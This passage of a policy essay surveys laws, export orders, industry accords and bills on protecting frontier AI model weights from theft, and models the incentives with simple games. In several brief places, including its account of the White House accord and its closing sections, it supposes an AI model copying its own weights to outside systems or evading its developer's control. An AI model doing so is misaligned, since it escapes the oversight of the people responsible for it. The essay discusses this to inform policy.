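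The Code exempts any model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Google's remark about comparable public models rests on the same idea, that there is little point in guarding what anyone can download. But the European exemption is much narrower than Google's matching clause, because a rival's badly guarded private model doesn't trigger it, and a model that only equals the best open-weight model isn't exempt.

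If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to eight months, the duty to guard a typical frontier model will lapse after about that long. Ending the duty then makes sense for theft but makes less sense for tampering, because an intruder who secretly changes an older model can still harm everyone who uses it. The exemption also doesn't specify which capabilities count. If an open-weight model were better overall but worse at AI research, a developer could argue that its own research model was exempt.

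The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show that they comply with the Act in ways other than following the Code. Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, including the power to demand information and order recalls. Under Article 101 of the Act, it can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It fines companies for breaking the Act rather than the Code, so a company that refused to sign must still protect its weights adequately.

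### Three state laws

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the framework must cover the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. Developers must also assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, which is how a model that automates AI research would mostly be used.

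Developers choose the level of security themselves. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that they may redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. The passages on weight security are therefore likely to be among the least informative, and a rival that wants assurance before it pays for SL4 will learn little from them.

SB 53 turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, because a large developer must follow the framework it publishes or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But if that framework contained a clause like Google's, the developer could protect a model as poorly as its rivals do and still comply. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that it wanted more transparency but that "collective safety" would also depend partly on the developers.

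New York initially set a stronger standard. The version of the RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required a safety protocol with "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That minimum was vague, but it would have let a court find a company's protection unreasonable even if the company had followed its own plan.

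In March 2026, Hochul signed changes to the Act that she had negotiated with the legislature, bringing it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* summarises the new version, which uses almost the same wording as California's law to require developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights.

New York could still set an enforceable minimum security standard. The amended Act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade, broad power to make and enforce rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) suggests that the department may try to take a similar lead on AI. The department has not yet said whether it will write rules on model weights.

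Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Developers' frameworks must cover the security of unreleased weights, and developers must publish any material change to their frameworks within 30 days, with a justification. If a developer weakened its policy, rivals would get no warning but would learn of it soon afterwards.

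The auditors must be independent and know frontier models. They get access to all necessary materials (DLA Piper, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditors report on whether the developer substantially complies, where it deviates, and how well its internal controls work. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

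State officials in Illinois receive only the redacted copy, whereas the EU's AI Office receives nearly everything. The audit checks whether a company meets its own commitments on weight security but doesn't require stronger ones, so a developer that promises SL2 and delivers it should pass, even if its model could automate AI research. Illinois also requires developers to report certain cases of unauthorised access to weights, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

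### Export orders and voluntary accords

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department added the weights of some advanced closed models to its export controls. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* describes a framework that limits exports of chips and weights and sets security requirements for storing advanced chips.

An export licence governs where a developer may deliberately send its weights but doesn't set rules for guarding them at home. Still, a company that needs a licence for each foreign copy will probably keep fewer copies abroad. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* pointed out that the department had not specifically addressed the status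 of the controls on weights.

In June 2026, the department went much further and ordered Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew the models from all users. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department lifted the order after 18 days.

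The order concerned who may have access and set no standard for preventing theft. Its legal reach is also uncertain. An essay for the Harvard Law Review points out that nobody has settled whether a company exports anything when someone abroad prompts its model and gets a reply. Because the order applied to only one developer, that developer lost business while its rivals carried on. A security requirement imposed on a single developer would make the collective-action problem worse.

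Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It lists protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries as a policy goal, but it sets no security requirements for developers' weights and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials decide which models qualify based on their hacking abilities, so a model that was excellent at AI research but mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

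The order does pay for some protection. It directs agencies to set up a clearinghouse with willing companies to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. If the clearinghouse finds a flaw in a program that every AI company uses, all of them benefit, and no company has to pay for the search alone.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the term Trump now prefers for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board.

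The accord, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes at length, does not mention theft of weights. It deals with what models can do and whether they behave as intended. The promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" would presumably cover a model that copied its own weights to an outside system, but not theft by a spy.

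The accord has no legal force. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't name a common auditor or test method. However, the signatories say they are committed to the controls whether or not the law requires them, and they don't make this conditional on other companies doing the same. They also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and those meetings are an obvious place to negotiate one for weight security.

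Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies run large clouds that host other developers' models, so the six signatories would have to use contracts to extend any shared standard to Microsoft and Amazon.

### Bills in Congress

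Congress had not passed a general law on frontier AI by November 2026, and most pending proposals dealt more with dangerous capabilities than with stolen weights.

The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before deploying them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days to review a model, or 60 with an extension, and that deployment would generally depend on following its recommendations. The agency would check whether the model could help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The review would come too late for a model that a developer had already been using internally.

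Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent threat of a disaster that would cause over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. Theft is not on that list, so poor weight security alone would not be grounds for blocking a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill.

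The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and replace them with other duties, including regular reviews by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The effect on weight security would depend on whether those evaluators had to examine it.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, introduced in October, would create voluntary standards for protecting models from foreign exploitation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The standards the bill specifies for model protection concern distillation rather than theft of weights.

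### A legal minimum

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that federal agencies should be able to set minimum safety measures and hold companies to them. The advocacy group's proposal covers safety in general, but an agency with that power could require SL3 protection for weights once a model noticeably speeds up AI research, and SL4 before any model can automate it.

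A minimum of this kind addresses both free riding and the harm to the public that an industry agreement leaves out. In the earlier game with two developers, securing weights would cost each developer 8, and neither would do it, although society as a whole would gain if both did. A fine above 6 would make each developer secure its weights whatever the other did. With a fine between 3 and 6, each would do so only if it expected the other to.

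Those figures hold only if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch one in four, the fine has to exceed 24. By this measure, California's maximum of $1 million per violation is far too small to make a large company pay for SL4. The EU could fine a company up to €600 million if its turnover is €20 billion, but that may still be less than the cost of a long delay in research. The Commission's power to order a recall is probably a stronger incentive.

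The minimum would also need a deadline well before the threshold, because SL4 takes so long to build. Under the EU Code, signatories estimate when their models will exceed the highest level of risk they have reached so far. A regulator could use these estimates to set a date for starting work and a later date for an inspection.

### Contracts, liability and public help

Governments can also make security a condition of something companies want. Congress has done this through section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which directs the Pentagon to develop cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys. The January 2025 export rule similarly tied access to chips to security. That month, Biden also issued an order offering federal land for AI data centres on conditions that included security measures. Trump revoked the order in July 2025.

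Like the cheap insurance a union offers its members, these conditions give contributors a private benefit. But they don't affect companies that can do without that benefit. CNA reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, so a condition in a defence contract would have given Anthropic, one of the leading developers, no reason to improve its security. Conditions on chips or electricity would be harder to avoid, because every frontier developer needs both.

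Liability would make a developer pay for harm that follows from a theft. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed strict liability for harms from advanced AI, under which victims would not have to prove carelessness. In principle, this makes a company consider other people's losses as well as its own, and lets it choose the cheapest effective defences.

Liability works badly for very large disasters. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion has a 1% chance per year of a theft that would cause $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $50 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its expected liability is at most $5 billion a year. If victims can trace the harm to the theft in only one case out of five, the expected liability falls to $1 billion. Liability also gives a company a reason not to look too hard for intruders, unless the law penalises it for failing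 to detect or report them.

Direct help from security agencies addresses the cost of securing model weights. RAND concluded that companies would probably need such help to reach SL5, and much of it would be useful for SL4 too. For example, intelligence agencies can vet staff more thoroughly than companies can.

In the two-developer game, securing its weights costs each developer 7, and neither gains from doing so even if the other does. If the government paid 3 of each developer's cost, the remaining cost of 4 would make the game an assurance problem, and the public would spend 6 on security it values at 20. If the government paid 5.5 for each, both would secure their weights whatever the other did, and the public would spend 11 for the same security. However, companies would have a reason to exaggerate their costs and might delay security work they would otherwise have paid for themselves.

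An antitrust safe harbour would protect developers that agree on security standards from claims that they are colluding against customers. It would help only companies that already want to cooperate. Congress gave companies similar protection in 2015 for exchanging information about cyber threats. A safe harbour for weight security could be just as narrow, covering the design of defences and the results of audits but excluding prices and release dates. A joint decision to delay a model until everyone had reached SL4 would be harder to classify, because it would improve security but also restrict competition.

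### Objections to binding rules

Security standards would cost small developers the most relative to their revenue. A security programme that costs $200 million a year takes 1% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue is $20 billion, and 40% if it is $500 million. Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting smaller developers. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the heavier duties in Illinois apply to developers that train models with over 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Anthropic's June 2026 framework, the basis of its draft bill, would cover developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.

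Exempting small developers is harmless only if their models are less dangerous. If they aren't, thieves will target those developers. If four of the five developers in the earlier example cut their yearly risk to 3% and an exempt one stays at 30%, the chance of at least one theft a year is 38%, compared with 14% if all five reach 3%. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation. It would be safer to apply the minimum to every model with the dangerous capability and help small developers pay for it.

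Another worry is that companies will complete the listed measures without becoming more secure. RAND gave the same warning about its own lists, and the drafters of the EU Code seem to have taken it seriously. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators and sharpened the reporting duties instead. The final Code lets developers replace a measure if they achieve its objective another way. That flexibility makes violations harder to prove, so a regulator needs staff who can judge the substitutes. The drafting chairs recommended enlarging the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and changing its hiring rules to attract better experts.

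Technical rules also become outdated quickly. If better algorithms still halve the computing power needed for a given performance every eight months, a developer can match a two-year-old model with an eighth of the computing power. A fixed threshold therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models, while growing budgets also push many ordinary models over it. The chairs wrote the EU security rules for about 5 to 15 companies, but they warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

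The chairs proposed regular reviews of the Code, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises SB 53 as hard to adapt. Legislators could set the goal in law, such as protection against a given class of attacker, and let an agency decide the thresholds and controls. New York's arrangement with its financial regulator could work this way.

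But this would give the agency considerable power, and the June 2026 order shows how a government might use it. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a secret letter without warning, and the world lost access to two leading models. A government could use security rules in the same way to punish a company it disliked. Anthropic's draft bill reflects this concern. Under the bill, only Commerce could seek to stop a model, and it would need a federal judge's order.

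Expensive rules could also leave only a few rich companies able to compete, and those companies might then have too much influence over the regulator. This objection is strongest against licences that decide who may build or release a model. A weight-security standard can be narrower. It can apply equally to every developer with a comparable model, allow appeals to a court, and give the government no say over what a model may answer or who may buy it.

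Existing weight-security laws don't ban open-weight models, though some people fear they will lead to a ban. The three state laws concern unreleased weights, and the EU's security duties end once a developer publishes the weights. This creates an odd incentive, because a developer could avoid the cost of SL4 by publishing. The Code partly closes this gap by letting signatories release a model only if they judge its overall risk acceptable. A law that required SL4 for a model that automates AI research but put no conditions on publishing it would be incoherent. For weaker models, governments can leave publication unrestricted and still require good security before release.

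### What a national rule achieves abroad

According to Crowell & Moring, the state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any developer whose models are available to users there, which includes practically every major frontier developer in the world. The EU also regulates foreign companies that sell there. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the EU Code may influence what people expect of frontier developers globally.

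A regulator can fine a foreign company's local business or keep its products out of the market, but it can't easily inspect a data centre in China. A Chinese developer with few customers in the United States has little to lose by ignoring American law. Some proposals deliberately leave such companies out. The AI Cyber Defense Act, for example, would exclude businesses headquartered in China from the work on standards, which makes sense if they are among the suspected copiers.

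The benefit of a national rule depends on how good the foreign models are. Suppose that four of the five developers are American and one is Chinese, and that an American law lowers the risk of theft from 30% to 3% at each of the four. If the Chinese model is equally capable, the chance of at least one theft falls from 83% to 38%. If it is too weak to matter, only the American developers count, and the chance falls from 76% to 11%. But if the Chinese model is just as good and thieves always find the least secure developer, the American law gives no protection.

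The Chinese government can probably get a Chinese company's model without breaking in, so securing American models denies it only the capabilities that Chinese models lack. That may delay it by months rather than years, but Representative George Whitesides, a sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act, defends the bill on the grounds that every month of keeping adversaries from stealing American progress is a month gained for building safeguards. His argument holds only if developers and governments use the time to build them.

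A national rule also protects against disgruntled employees, tampering and models that copy themselves to outside computers, whatever other countries do. If most frontier AI companies are American, a law that binds all of them would give Google much less reason to worry that its closest competitors are saving money on security.

### What an agreement with China would need

Two companies that fear the same thieves each gain when the other improves its security, but two rival states can steal from each other, so each may benefit when the other's defences are weak. The United States wants Chinese laboratories to keep out criminals and third countries, but it may not want them to keep out American spies. China presumably takes the same view of American laboratories.

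The two governments could more easily agree on measures against dangers that neither wants. Each could require its own developers to meet a common standard of protection against criminal groups and insiders, roughly SL3, and to prevent models from copying themselves out of the developers' systems. The governments could also warn each other quickly if a dangerous model left its developer's control, perhaps with a deadline like the EU's five days. Both would have to agree on which capabilities trigger these duties and accept some common tests for those capabilities.

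A promise between governments not to steal each other's models would be much weaker. In 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. Within a few years, US officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. It also did not cover spying for national security, which is how both states would classify stealing a model that automates AI research. Each would therefore still want SL4 protection against the other, even with a treaty.

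Verification would be difficult because neither government will show the other how its defences work. Inspectors from a country both trust might confirm physical features of a declared site, such as the absence of an outside network connection, but they couldn't rule out an undeclared copy of the weights elsewhere. Incident reports would help only if each government believed the other was not hiding its failures.

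The agreement would also have to cover publication. Several leading Chinese developers release their weights, and a treaty that dealt only with theft would lose its purpose as soon as one of them, or an American company, published a model that could automate AI research. Before such a model exists, both governments would have to be willing to stop their own companies from publishing one, and neither has promised to do so.
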